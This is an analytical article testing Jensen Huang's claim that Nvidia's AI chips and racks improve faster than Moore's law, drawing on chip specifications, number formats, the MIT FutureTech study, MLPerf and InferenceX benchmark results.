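# Jensen Huang's 2025 claim that Nvidia's AI chips outpace Moore's law

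## What Huang said and what Moore's law says

In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's systems were improving "way faster than Moore's Law", and that AI would become cheaper to run as a result. Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. It first built them to draw the images in video games, but they also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. After researchers trained AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, on Nvidia's chips in 2012, the company grew into the main supplier of AI hardware. Moore's law, long the usual yardstick for progress in computing, is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles at a regular interval.

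AI companies use Nvidia's chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits a large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and each new token takes another pass through the model. The cost of an answer therefore depends on how many tokens it takes and on the cost of each token, which is the cost Huang's claim is about.

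### The statements of January 2025

Huang gave the opening keynote of CES, a consumer-electronics trade show in Las Vegas, on January 6, 2025. NVIDIA (2025) put the audience at over 6,000. He spent much of the 90 minutes on graphics cards, robots and cars, but also presented the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs of the new Blackwell generation work as one machine. He said that one generation had cut the cost of training AI models by a factor of three.

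Huang made the remark about Moore's law the next morning, in an interview with the news site TechCrunch. TechSpot, which reported on the interview, says he also made the claim in the keynote, but the phrase appears neither in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA CES 2025 Keynote Live Coverage* (2025) nor in the full text of the speech in Wallstreetcn's *RTX 5090 makes a stunning debut* (2025). Huang told TechCrunch that Nvidia's AI chips were 1,000 times better than those of a decade earlier, and that the new rack ran inference more than 30 times faster than its predecessor, the H100. He explained that Nvidia designs the chip, the system around it and the software together, and so can "innovate across the entire stack".

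Huang explained the economics at a press session the same day, transcribed in GamesBeat's *In the future, we will all manage our own AI agents* (2025). A reporter asked about o3, an OpenAI model announced a few weeks before. Some of its runs on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, had cost thousands of dollars. Huang answered that Blackwell had some 30 or 40 times the inference performance of Hopper, the previous generation, and that this cut the cost by the same factor because "the data center costs about the same". He said Moore's law had mattered because it "drove down computing costs". When he spoke of GPUs gaining 1,000 or 10,000 times in ten years, he meant that the cost of computing had fallen by as much.

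The cost of a token is the hourly cost of running the system, including its purchase price spread over its life, divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Producing 30 times as many tokens per hour cuts the cost per token to a thirtieth only if the hourly cost stays the same. Nvidia does not always assume a constant hourly cost. Its annual letter for 2025, NVIDIA (2025), pairs 30 times faster inference with a cost of ownership 25 times lower.

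The claim addressed two worries at the time. One was the expense of models like o3, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Huang had said in the keynote that 20 or 30 tokens a second is about as fast as a person can read, but that a model that reasons with itself first needs to produce them far faster and more cheaply. In February 2025 Nvidia told investors that such reasoning can require 100 times more computing per task than a one-shot answer, according to StatementDog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. At that ratio, even if the cost of computing fell thirtyfold, a reasoned answer would still cost about three times as much as a one-shot answer had on the old hardware.

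The other worry was that AI progress was stalling. Huang replied that there were now three "scaling laws", which describe how models improve when developers use more computing in initial training, in later refinement, and while the model works on a question. All three depend on computing being affordable and on people buying a lot of it. Those purchases mattered a lot to Nvidia, which was then worth $3.33 trillion. Later that month DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, unsettled investors with R1, a reasoning model that reportedly ran at a fraction of the usual cost, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day (Fortune, 2025).

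### The forecast, and an older "new law"

In No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on AI Chip Design, Scaling Data Centers* (2024), a podcast episode from November 7, two months before CES, Huang said that Nvidia hoped to double or triple performance every year for the next ten years. The cost and energy for a given amount of work would fall by the same factor each year. He compared this with Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every couple of years, and said that Nvidia would be on "some kind of a hyper Moore's Law curve". Huang had expressed this as a hope, but in January NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights* (2025), a set of slides, reprinted a line from the financial weekly Barron's in which he "predicts" such a pace.

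Huang said the gains would come "at scale, not at chip", according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024), meaning at the level of a whole data center. He named two sources. The first was co-design, in which engineers change the algorithm to suit the hardware and the hardware to suit the algorithm. His example was the move from storing numbers in 64 bits to 32, 16, 8 and now 4, since shorter numbers allow faster, coarser arithmetic. The second was to treat the network between the chips as part of the computer and have it do some of the computation, which is why Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. Software also contributed. When one of the hosts mentioned that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen 240-fold in about 18 months, Huang replied that Nvidia, on its own layer, had made Hopper chips five times faster at running Llama,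 Meta's openly available model, in about a year, with no change to the model. Five times is far short of 240, so a falling price for AI is poor evidence by itself of how fast the hardware is improving.

The idea goes back to 2018, when Huang said at GTC, Nvidia's own conference, that its GPUs had sped up molecular simulation, not AI, 25 times in five years, while Moore's law gave ten times. He announced that "there's a new law going on". *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, supplied the name and reported Huang's argument that people should count advances in architecture, memory, the links between chips and algorithms as well as in circuits. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal spread the name in 2020 and tied it to AI. He cited a figure from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, for an important class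 of AI calculations, which sped up 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020. A later Nvidia article, *Heeding Huang's Law*, gave a figure of 1,000 times in a decade for a single GPU, with only a small part of the gain coming from smaller transistors.

Huang's law in that form is about one chip. The 30-fold figure of January 2025 and the hyper Moore's law of November 2024 are about racks and data centers, and Huang switched between the two without saying so. He also changed his baseline. In a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO*, he put Moore's law at 100 times a decade and AI at "somewhere near 100,000x". He called this "Moore's law squared", although the square of 100 is 10,000.

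Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech argued in 2020 that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's, that eight years of data were too few, and that chip designers had been making the easiest improvements. He proposed waiting until 2030 to judge. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the history of chips, revisited these objections in 2025 and partly accepted the last, since designers can make changes like the move to shorter numbers only so many times. It proposed a weaker form of the law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but the gains shrink each year.

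### What Moore's law is about

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published his forecast in the magazine Electronics on April 19, 1965. Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he had plotted five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended the line through them to 1975. Each point was the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Below that number, fewer components share the cost of making and packaging the chip, and above it, defects spoil too many of the chips. Moore found that the lowest-cost number of components had doubled every 12 months, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. That year, by then at Intel, he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. People often quote an 18-month version as a forecast of performance, but Moore did not make that forecast.

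Moore's law in either form is about the number of transistors. It does not predict speed or the price of a finished computer. But cost was part of it from the beginning, and Moore later said that "Moore's law is really about economics." He was tracking the cheapest way to make a component, and he expected that by 1970 one would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965.

The link to speed came from a separate pattern, known as Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion makes it faster and reduces its power use. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, the transistor takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space, so the chip can do up to 2.8 times as much switching per second without giving off more heat. Moore had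 anticipated the general idea in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster "for the same power per unit area", as Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* notes. For about three decades Dennard scaling turned extra transistors into faster computers with little increase in power use, and people came to use "Moore's law" for the gains in speed and power efficiency as well as the growth in transistor counts.

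Dennard scaling ended around 2006. Very small transistors leak current, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, and denser chips ran hotter. Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single stream of instructions fell behind. This is the background to Huang's remark at the press session that "Moore's Law has slowed", which he explained by saying that transistor performance was barely improving from one generation to the next. He repeated the remark in 2026 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, where he gave the slowing of Dennard scaling as the cause. He uses "Moore's law" in its popular sense of cheaper and faster computing, so he is comparing the performance of Nvidia's systems with a law that is strictly about transistor counts.

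### The rates compared

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(10/T) in a decade, so small differences in T lead to very large differences in growth.

| Rate | Growth per year | Gain in ten years | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 32 times | Moore in 1975; Huang's baseline in November 2024 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 59% | about 100 times | Popular version; Huang's baseline in 2018 and with Benioff |
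| Doubling every year | 100% | about 1,000 times | Moore in 1965; low end of hyper Moore's law |
| Tripling every year | 200% | about 59,000 times | High end of hyper Moore's law |

A thousandfold gain in a decade is thus about 30 times what Moore's law gives in its 1975 form, and ten times what the popular version gives. It only equals Moore's law at its fastest, the 1965 rate of doubling every year. Huang, however, told the press at CES that doubling performance every year, and so halving cost, was "way faster than Moore's Law at its best".

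Huang said that the marginal cost of computing had fallen by a factor of a million in 20 years. That is a halving every year, which agrees with his figure of 1,000 times a decade. In the same answer he also mentioned 10,000 times, which is inconsistent with that rate because performance would have to grow 2.5 times every year. His "double or triple" forecast is loose, because tripling every year for ten years gives almost 60 times the gain of doubling. His boldest figure is the new rack's 30-fold gain in a single generation, which is close to what the 1975 form of Moore's law predicts for a decade.

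Whether the claim is true therefore depends less on Moore's law than on the basis for Nvidia's numbers. The company and its critics disagree about the measure of performance, the workload and the price.

Moore counted the components on a chip, which anyone with a microscope could check, but performance has no comparable unit. A chip that handles 4-bit numbers does more operations per second than one that handles 16-bit numbers, but the operations are different. Nvidia includes the gain from such changes, while a stricter comparison would hold the number format fixed. Since 2018, Huang has replied that users care about finished work and should count every improvement that speeds it up.

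That reply moves the argument to whole systems, where the result depends on which model the system runs and how quickly each user wants an answer. The figure of 30 times comes from one combination of the two, and a buyer with a smaller model or users who can wait longer may see a much smaller gain. Huang's promise of cheaper inference also assumes that a data center costs about the same from one generation to the next, but Nvidia sets the price of its chips and can keep part of any gain for itself.

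## How much faster each chip has become

Nvidia's thousandfold figure for a single GPU refers to peak arithmetic speed, the number of calculations the chip can do per second when every part of it is in use. This speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, presented the figure in August 2023 at Hot Chips, an annual conference of chip engineers.

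### Nvidia's breakdown of the gain

Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) charts the rise in chip speed from about 4 trillion operations a second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. NVIDIA divides this 1,000-fold gain into four factors: 16 from simpler number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. Most of these work by saving energy. Heat has limited chips since Dennard scaling ended, so a chip that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second.

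Most of a neural network's computation is multiplication. To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy to a quarter. The K20X, which Nvidia had designed for graphics and scientific computing, ran neural networks on 32-bit numbers. The H100 can use 8-bit numbers, which halves the length twice and gives Dally's factor of 16.

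Complex instructions help by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add the result to a third grid, all in one instruction. Each of these instructions performs 128 operations, which use 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

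Many of a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are close to zero and contribute little. To use sparsity, a developer can set two of every four neighboring weights to zero and then retrain the network to make up for the loss. Nvidia's data-center chips since the A100 of 2020 can skip those zeros, which doubles their peak speed, but they run no faster on a network that hasn't been prepared this way.

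Only the factor of 2.5 for manufacturing comes from Moore's law. Over the decade Nvidia moved from a "28-nanometer" process to a "5-nanometer" one, which packs in more and smaller transistors. The other three factors come from getting more useful arithmetic out of the transistors. The factors overlap somewhat, since Nvidia also needed transistors to build the tensor cores, but the breakdown supports Huang's view that Moore's law in the narrow sense now accounts for little of the progress.

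In a lecture in Singapore in May 2026, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), Dally said the gain had reached 5,000 times in 12 years. Number formats contributed a factor of 32, manufacturing 3 and sparsity 2. A new factor of 2 came from joining two dies, or pieces of silicon, in each Blackwell GPU. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of this, and he later said the overall figure is "really 2,500". The remaining factor, about 13, came from complex instructions. A gain of 5,000 times in 12 years is a doubling every year, the low end of Huang's forecast, while a doubling every two years would have given 64 times.

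### The comparison of 2024

In June 2024, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang showed a steeper version of the curve, with a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. Performance rose from 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 for Blackwell. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculated the exact ratio as 1,053 and estimated that ordinary processors had improved four- or fivefold over the same period.

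The P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), while Blackwell's is for 4-bit numbers (FP4) and assumes sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*, which attributes the 20,000 figure to the B200, called the comparison "not exactly an apples-to-apples" one, though sensible for inference. According to Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, only the version of the chip in Nvidia's GB200 module reaches that figure, and a B200 sold on its own is about 10% slower.

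Dividing the speedup by two corrects for sparsity. Dividing it by another four corrects for the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, since speed on Nvidia's tensor cores usually doubles when numbers have half as many bits.

| What the Blackwell figure includes | TFLOP/s | Gain over the P100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, sparsity, two dies | 20,000 | 1,053 times |
| 4-bit numbers, two dies | 10,000 | 526 times |
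| 16-bit numbers, two dies | 2,500 | 132 times |
| 16-bit numbers, one die | 1,250 | 66 times |
| *Doubling every two years, for comparison* | | *16 times* |

The case for removing sparsity is the stronger of the two. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote in 2025 that Nvidia quotes its headline speeds with a form of sparsity "which no one uses". If that is right, half of the 20,000 is of no use to buyers.

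The remaining gain is still about 130 times, eight times what Moore's law in its 1975 form would give. But much of it came in one step, when the V100 succeeded the P100 in 2017. The V100 was the first of Nvidia's flagship chips with tensor cores, and it did 125 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, more than six times as many as the P100. From the V100 to Blackwell, the gain is 20 times in seven years, or 10 times per die, while doubling every two years would have given 11. So since tensor cores arrived, one die working in a fixed format has roughly kept pace with Moore's law. The number of transistors per die has grown more slowly, from 54 billion on the A100 to 104 billion on each Blackwell die, not quite a doubling in four years.

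### The MIT study

The result of comparing two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Huang's law, whose 2024 version rests on five chips, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They also object to mixing number formats, which they consider questionable for describing past progress and "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress, because the formats cannot keep getting shorter.

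The four researchers, who work at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They took each chip's peak speed mostly from Nvidia's own documents. For each format, they fitted the curve *speed = αe^(βt)*, where *t* is the release year. On a logarithmic scale, this curve is a straight line with slope β, which gives the yearly growth, e^β − 1, and the doubling time, ln 2 / β. The slope depends on every chip, not just the first and last.

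| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, 2024 version | 138% | 0.8 years |
| 16-bit speed with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years |
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| *Moore's law, 1975 form* | *41%* | *2 years* |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |

At 62% a year, speed grows about 127-fold in a decade. That is four times the growth Moore's law gives, and Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPUs have outpaced it. The 127-fold gain is about an eighth of the thousandfold gain that Nvidia advertises. The evidence is weaker for Huang's stronger claim that Nvidia is "way faster than Moore's Law at its best". When the researchers kept only the fastest chip of each year, they found growth of 69% a year, slightly below the rate that an earlier study had measured for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s.

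Some of the study's choices favor Nvidia. Its chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those chips, which introduces one change of format into the trend. They argue that the older chips could only emulate 16-bit arithmetic, so users did gain when the hardware arrived. The researchers also count two joined dies as one chip and use peak speeds, which assume a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

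The estimate also depends on the choice of chips. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, which is slower than Moore's law. It included 170 devices, from other makers as well as Nvidia, and tracked ordinary cores and tensor cores separately, so neither trend included the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two types of core belong in one trend because they compete for the same space on the chip. That seems right for buyers of AI hardware, who did get the extra speed. Epoch AI's approach has some merit for forecasting, because Nvidia can introduce tensor cores only once.

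Nvidia achieved part of the gain by giving up speed on 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need. The H100's tensor cores reach 67 TFLOP/s on these numbers, while the B200's reach only 40. The 2025 B300 has so few 64-bit units that the researchers left it out of the 64-bit part of their comparison of top chips.

### Memory

The lowest figure in the table, for memory bandwidth, may matter most for inference. Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. To produce one token, the chip must read every weight the model uses. When serving a single user, it uses each weight for just one multiplication, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, with each reading of the weights shared among them, but each user then gets tokens more slowly.

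A version of the P100 could read 732 gigabytes a second from memory, and the B200 can read 8,000. That is an 11-fold increase in eight years, compared with the 16-fold increase that Moore's law would give. By this measure, a single chip has not outpaced Moore's law, unless the gain from storing numbers in fewer bits is counted.

There is a good case for counting smaller number formats here, because a chip that stores each weight in fewer bits can read more weights per second. Nvidia's 4-bit format actually takes up 4.5 bits per number. With it, the B200 reads about 39 times as many weights per second as the P100 did with 16-bit numbers, an improvement that again exceeds Moore's law. The change of format therefore relieves a real bottleneck, the speed of reading weights, even though it looks like an accounting trick in a comparison of peak speeds.

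### Whether shorter numbers count as progress

Nvidia defends shorter number formats as a real improvement wherever the model's answers stay as good. The early reductions in precision support this. Researchers found that many of a network's calculations could use less precise numbers and still give equally accurate answers, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by StatNano (2023). Keeping answers accurate was already harder at 8 bits. The H100 uses 8-bit numbers only for certain parts of a large model, and switches between two versions of the format, one slightly more precise and one with a wider range.

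A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Smith wrote at the launch that whether this was enough for inference would "make or break Blackwell". Nvidia uses two techniques to make it enough. Most weights lie close to zero, but a few lie far out, and stretching the 16 values to reach them would leave wide gaps and cause large rounding errors in the many small weights. Nvidia first narrows the range, moves the outlying weights to its edge, and chooses the edge that minimizes the total error. It also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which adds half a bit per number.

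Dally said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture that the narrowing alone makes 4 bits almost as good as 6. He was comparing the rounding error in the stored numbers. A small rounding error makes good answers more likely, but it does not show that a model answers as well in 4 bits as in 16. The Next Platform accepts that the shorter format does no substantial harm to language models. Del Sozzo and colleagues are more guarded. They point out that accuracy falls as numbers get shorter, and that methods for limiting the loss usually have to suit the data and field.

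Training is more demanding than inference. Nvidia designed Blackwell's 4-bit mode with inference in mind and, according to Smith, was aiming for 8-bit training. A developer who trains in 8 bits without sparsity gets 5,000 TFLOP/s from the fastest Blackwell chip, which is about 260 times the P100's speed and a quarter of the advertised gain.

Even if 4-bit answers are as good, the gain from using fewer bits is hard to repeat. Two more halvings would leave a single bit. If each doubled speed, as is usual, chips would become four times as fast, which is about a year and a half of progress at the 138% a year of Huang's law. Complex instructions can add little more speed either, since Dally puts the remaining overhead at about 11%. The dies are already about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, so a bigger GPU needs more dies and more power.

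Nvidia relied heavily on these sources for Blackwell. The fastest version of Blackwell has five times the H100's peak speed when each chip uses its shortest number format. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, and the second die doubles it again, which leaves a gain of about 25% from everything else. Huang claimed a 30-fold gain for inference on the new rack, so the rest of that gain has to come from how the system links its chips and how Nvidia ran the comparison.

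Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because so many of the gains came from short-term measures of this kind. Dally is more hopeful. He told the Singapore audience that formats can go well below four bits, and that clever coding can store some numbers in less than one bit on average. He conceded that the next step would be harder than the first ones, but saw room for "a bunch of doublings" and spoke of continuing to double performance with every generation. Nvidia's last few generations arrived two years apart, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so doubling performance with each one would match the pace of Moore's law.

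## How much faster whole systems run AI models

Huang answers doubts about peak speed by saying that nobody runs a large model on a single chip. At GTC in March 2026, he recalled that he used to hold up a chip when he talked about Hopper. When he talks about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, he means "the entire system", according to NVIDIA's transcript (2026). He argues that designing all the system's parts together brings gains that don't appear in any chip's specifications. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agrees. He argues in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that engineers who tune the model, the low-level software and the chip together can turn a string of twofold gains into a hundredfold one.

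In NVIDIA's own comparison, Blackwell offers twice as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Hopper but 35 times as many tokens. The 35-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of test, but there is a real mechanism behind it.

### Why it helps to link 72 GPUs

Most leading labs now use mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) illustrates this with R1, the DeepSeek model that most of the tests below use. R1 has 671 billion weights but needs only 37 billion for any one token, because the router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer.

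This saves arithmetic but not memory. Different tokens use different experts, so a system with many users has to keep every expert in memory, and each time a GPU reads an expert's weights, it uses them for only a few tokens.

In a Hopper server, Nvidia's fast NVLink connection joins eight GPUs. If they divide the experts evenly, each GPU holds 32 from every layer. An operator with 64 GPUs could run eight such servers, each with its own copy of the model, or spread one set of experts across all 64 GPUs, so that each holds only four per layer. Spreading the experts this way leaves each GPU more memory for its users' conversations, so it can serve more people at once. It also has fewer expert weights to read at each step. Each expert receives tokens from the users of 64 GPUs instead of eight, so one reading of its weights serves eight times as many tokens.

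The drawback is more traffic between GPUs, because in every layer with experts, each GPU has to send its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and wait for the results. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second from each GPU, while the InfiniBand network between servers typically carries 50 to 100. Hopper systems have to use the slower network when they spread the experts over more than eight GPUs, while the NVL72 rack can spread them over 72 before it needs that network.

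When running R1 at 60 tokens per second for each user, a GPU in the GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. Both use the same Blackwell dies, but the B200 has fast links to only seven other GPUs.

### Why there is no single speed

An operator who serves more users at once on the same rack raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second, because the users share each reading of the weights. This makes each token cheaper but lowers interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Patel and colleagues estimate that on B200 chips, a million output tokens from R1 cost about $0.56 when each user gets 50 tokens a second, and about $4, or seven times as much, when each user gets 125.

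A fair comparison of two machines therefore has to use the same interactivity for both, and the result depends on the level chosen. At low speeds, even an older system can serve large groups of users and keep its GPUs busy. As the required speed rises, the older system has to shrink those groups first, and its output falls sharply while the newer one still performs well. At very high speeds, there are so few users that the work fits within eight GPUs, so the rack's extra links help little. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack had almost no advantage over the B200 and cost more per token.

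### The conditions behind the 30-fold claim

The figure Huang cited at CES comes from one point on this curve. Nvidia gives the conditions in a footnote on the rack's product page. The system has five seconds to produce the first token and must then produce one every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second for each user, which Nvidia calls "real time". Each request has 32,768 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, and the comparison is with H100 servers joined by InfiniBand. Nvidia advertises the result for a "trillion-parameter" model, and the footnote lists a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters (weights) for a separate training figure. Nvidia labels the numbers "projected performance", so the 30-fold figure was a forecast.

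Nvidia first presented the claim at GTC in March 2024. A few weeks later, Patel and Nishball criticized it in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (2024). They found that the GB200 used 4-bit numbers while the Hopper system used 8-bit ones, although Hopper could also have saved memory by storing its weights in 4 bits. Nvidia had also split the arithmetic of every layer across 64 Hopper GPUs, which forces them all to combine their results several times per layer over the slow network. Patel and Nishball called this the worst possible layout for Hopper. In their analysis, throughput per GPU fell by about 23% when such a split went beyond eight GPUs, with almost no gain in speed, and fell further beyond 16 and 32. They considered the scenario realistic apart from the number formats, but not representative of the market.

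### The MLPerf results

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit their own results on fixed models under common rules. In the offline test, the system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system must meet response-time limits. NVIDIA published figures for R1 on its GB300 racks from the September 2025 round, and reported new ones for the same racks in April 2026.

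| Tokens per second per GPU | H200, 2025 | GB200, 2025 | GB300, 2025 | GB300, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1,253 | 4,024 | 5,842 | 9,821 |
| Server | 556 | 2,327 | 2,907 | 8,064 |

The GB200 rack produced 29 times as many tokens as the H200 server in the offline test and 38 times as many in the server test. These totals are near Huang's figure of 30 mainly because the rack has 72 GPUs and the server has eight. Per GPU, the gains were 3.2 and 4.2 times. Huang compared the rack with a cluster of H100 servers, so this mismatch does not explain his figure, and the MLPerf results of 2025 fall well short of it.

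They also need some caution because MLCommons did not verify the Hopper results, output per GPU is not one of its primary metrics, and Nvidia's Blackwell entries extensively used 4-bit numbers. Companies also choose which systems and tests to enter, which is one reason The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes different chipmakers' results as only partly comparable.

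The last column of the table shows the gains from software alone. In six months, the same hardware became 2.8 times faster in the server test and 1.7 times faster offline. The gains were smaller, 1.5 and 1.2 times, on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. With the new software, a GB300 GPU achieved 14.5 times the H200's 2025 result in the server test and 7.8 times offline. Comparing new software with old is probably not very unfair to the H200, because Patel and colleagues saw no improvement in a single H200 server over four months. Nvidia's software already ran it close to its theoretical limit.

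Other updates brought even larger gains. NVIDIA reported up to five times better performance from GB200 racks at high interactivity within four months. One technique, multi-token prediction, has the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them in a single pass. At 150 tokens per second per user, it cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 rack from about $2.35 to $0.11, according to Patel and colleagues. Buyers get these gains without buying a new chip, which supports Huang's view that software should be counted as part of the improvement. But the gains come fastest while a system is new, and Hopper's software had little room left to improve.

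### InferenceX and the speech at GTC

SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, InferenceX, comes closer to testing Huang's argument because it measures each system across a range of speeds. It uses nearly 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia supplied hardware, and its engineers helped tune both the Hopper and Blackwell systems. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that a GB300 GPU running R1 produced up to 100 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 116 tokens a second. When both used 8-bit numbers, the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many.

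The Hopper system in this comparison was also optimized. It spread the model's experts over several servers, used multi-token prediction, and had separate groups of GPUs for reading the prompt and writing the answer. Patel and colleagues concluded that Huang had "under promised" in 2024, and that the jokes about his arithmetic should stop for a while. Their conclusion is fair about the size of the possible gain, but the test does not confirm the original projection, because R1 is about a third the size of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model and users in the test received tokens almost six times as fast.

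Nvidia draws its headline figures from the same benchmark, with the H200 as the baseline. At 116 tokens per second per user, it gives these numbers:

| | H200 | GB300 NVL72 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 90 | 6,000 | about 65 times |
| Tokens per second per megawatt | 54,000 | 2.8 million | about 50 times |
| Cost per GPU per hour | $1.41 | $2.65 | about 2 times |
| Cost per million tokens | $4.20 | $0.12 | 35 times lower |

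At GTC a month later, Huang said that Moore's law "would probably give us one and a half times more performance" over the H200, and that nobody would have expected 35 times. He added that Patel had accused him of sandbagging, because the true figure was 50. Huang's estimate for Moore's law is somewhat low, since doubling every two years would give a gain of 2.8 times between the first Hopper chip in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025. But the difference is small compared with a gain of 35 or 50 times, if those figures hold for ordinary use.

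### Other speeds and other models

The improvement over Hopper depends on how fast the system serves each user. Patel and colleagues put the gain in tokens per dollar at 65 times when each user gets 116 tokens per second, but 9.7 times at 40. They found that a mid-range provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, served R1 at about 35 tokens per second, so the lower figure is closer to what most users of that model received. At that speed, a group of B200 servers, rather than a rack, had the lowest cost in one of their tests.

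If the ratio of costs is the same as at the higher speed, a gain of 9.7 times per dollar is about 15 times per GPU, close to the 14.5 times in MLPerf's server test. So at moderate speeds, a Blackwell GPU in a rack with mature software does the work of roughly 15 Hopper GPUs on a model like R1. This is about half of what Huang claimed, but still much more than the chip's specifications suggest.

The larger ratios partly reflect how poorly Hopper performs at high speeds. Few operators would use an H200 to offer a service where it produces only 90 tokens a second. Nvidia replies that coding assistants and other AI agents need these speeds because they take many steps in a row. That is a reasonable argument for buyers who sell such services. But InferenceX's February tests used random text of fixed length and, unlike a real coding agent, did not reuse the stored parts of earlier prompts.

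Results for other models vary more. On GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller model that fits in one server, Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X chip produced a little over twice as many tokens as the Hopper chips. Blackwell did better than the AMD chip, but they do not report a gain close to 100 times. By mid-2026, InferenceX also included several cases in which the rack performed worse than an eight-GPU server of its own generation. The table combines SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

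| Model | Tokens per second per user | Rack | Cost per million tokens, rack | Cost per million tokens, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5/5.1 | 47 | GB300 | $0.11 | $0.35 |
| GLM 5/5.1 | 67 | GB300 | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| GLM 5/5.1 | 88 | GB300 | $1.22 | $0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | GB200 | $5.92 | about $2.15 |
| Qwen3.5 | 200 | GB200 | $0.55 | about $0.11 |

In the three rows for GLM, a Chinese model, the rack's large advantage at 47 tokens a second becomes a large disadvantage at 88, as expected. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because the rack used 8-bit numbers and the server used 4-bit ones. In a separate test with recorded sessions of coding agents, a GB300 rack using 4-bit numbers ran Qwen3.5 at half the cost of the server, which used 8-bit ones. In the DeepSeek comparison, both systems used 4-bit numbers but ran different software.

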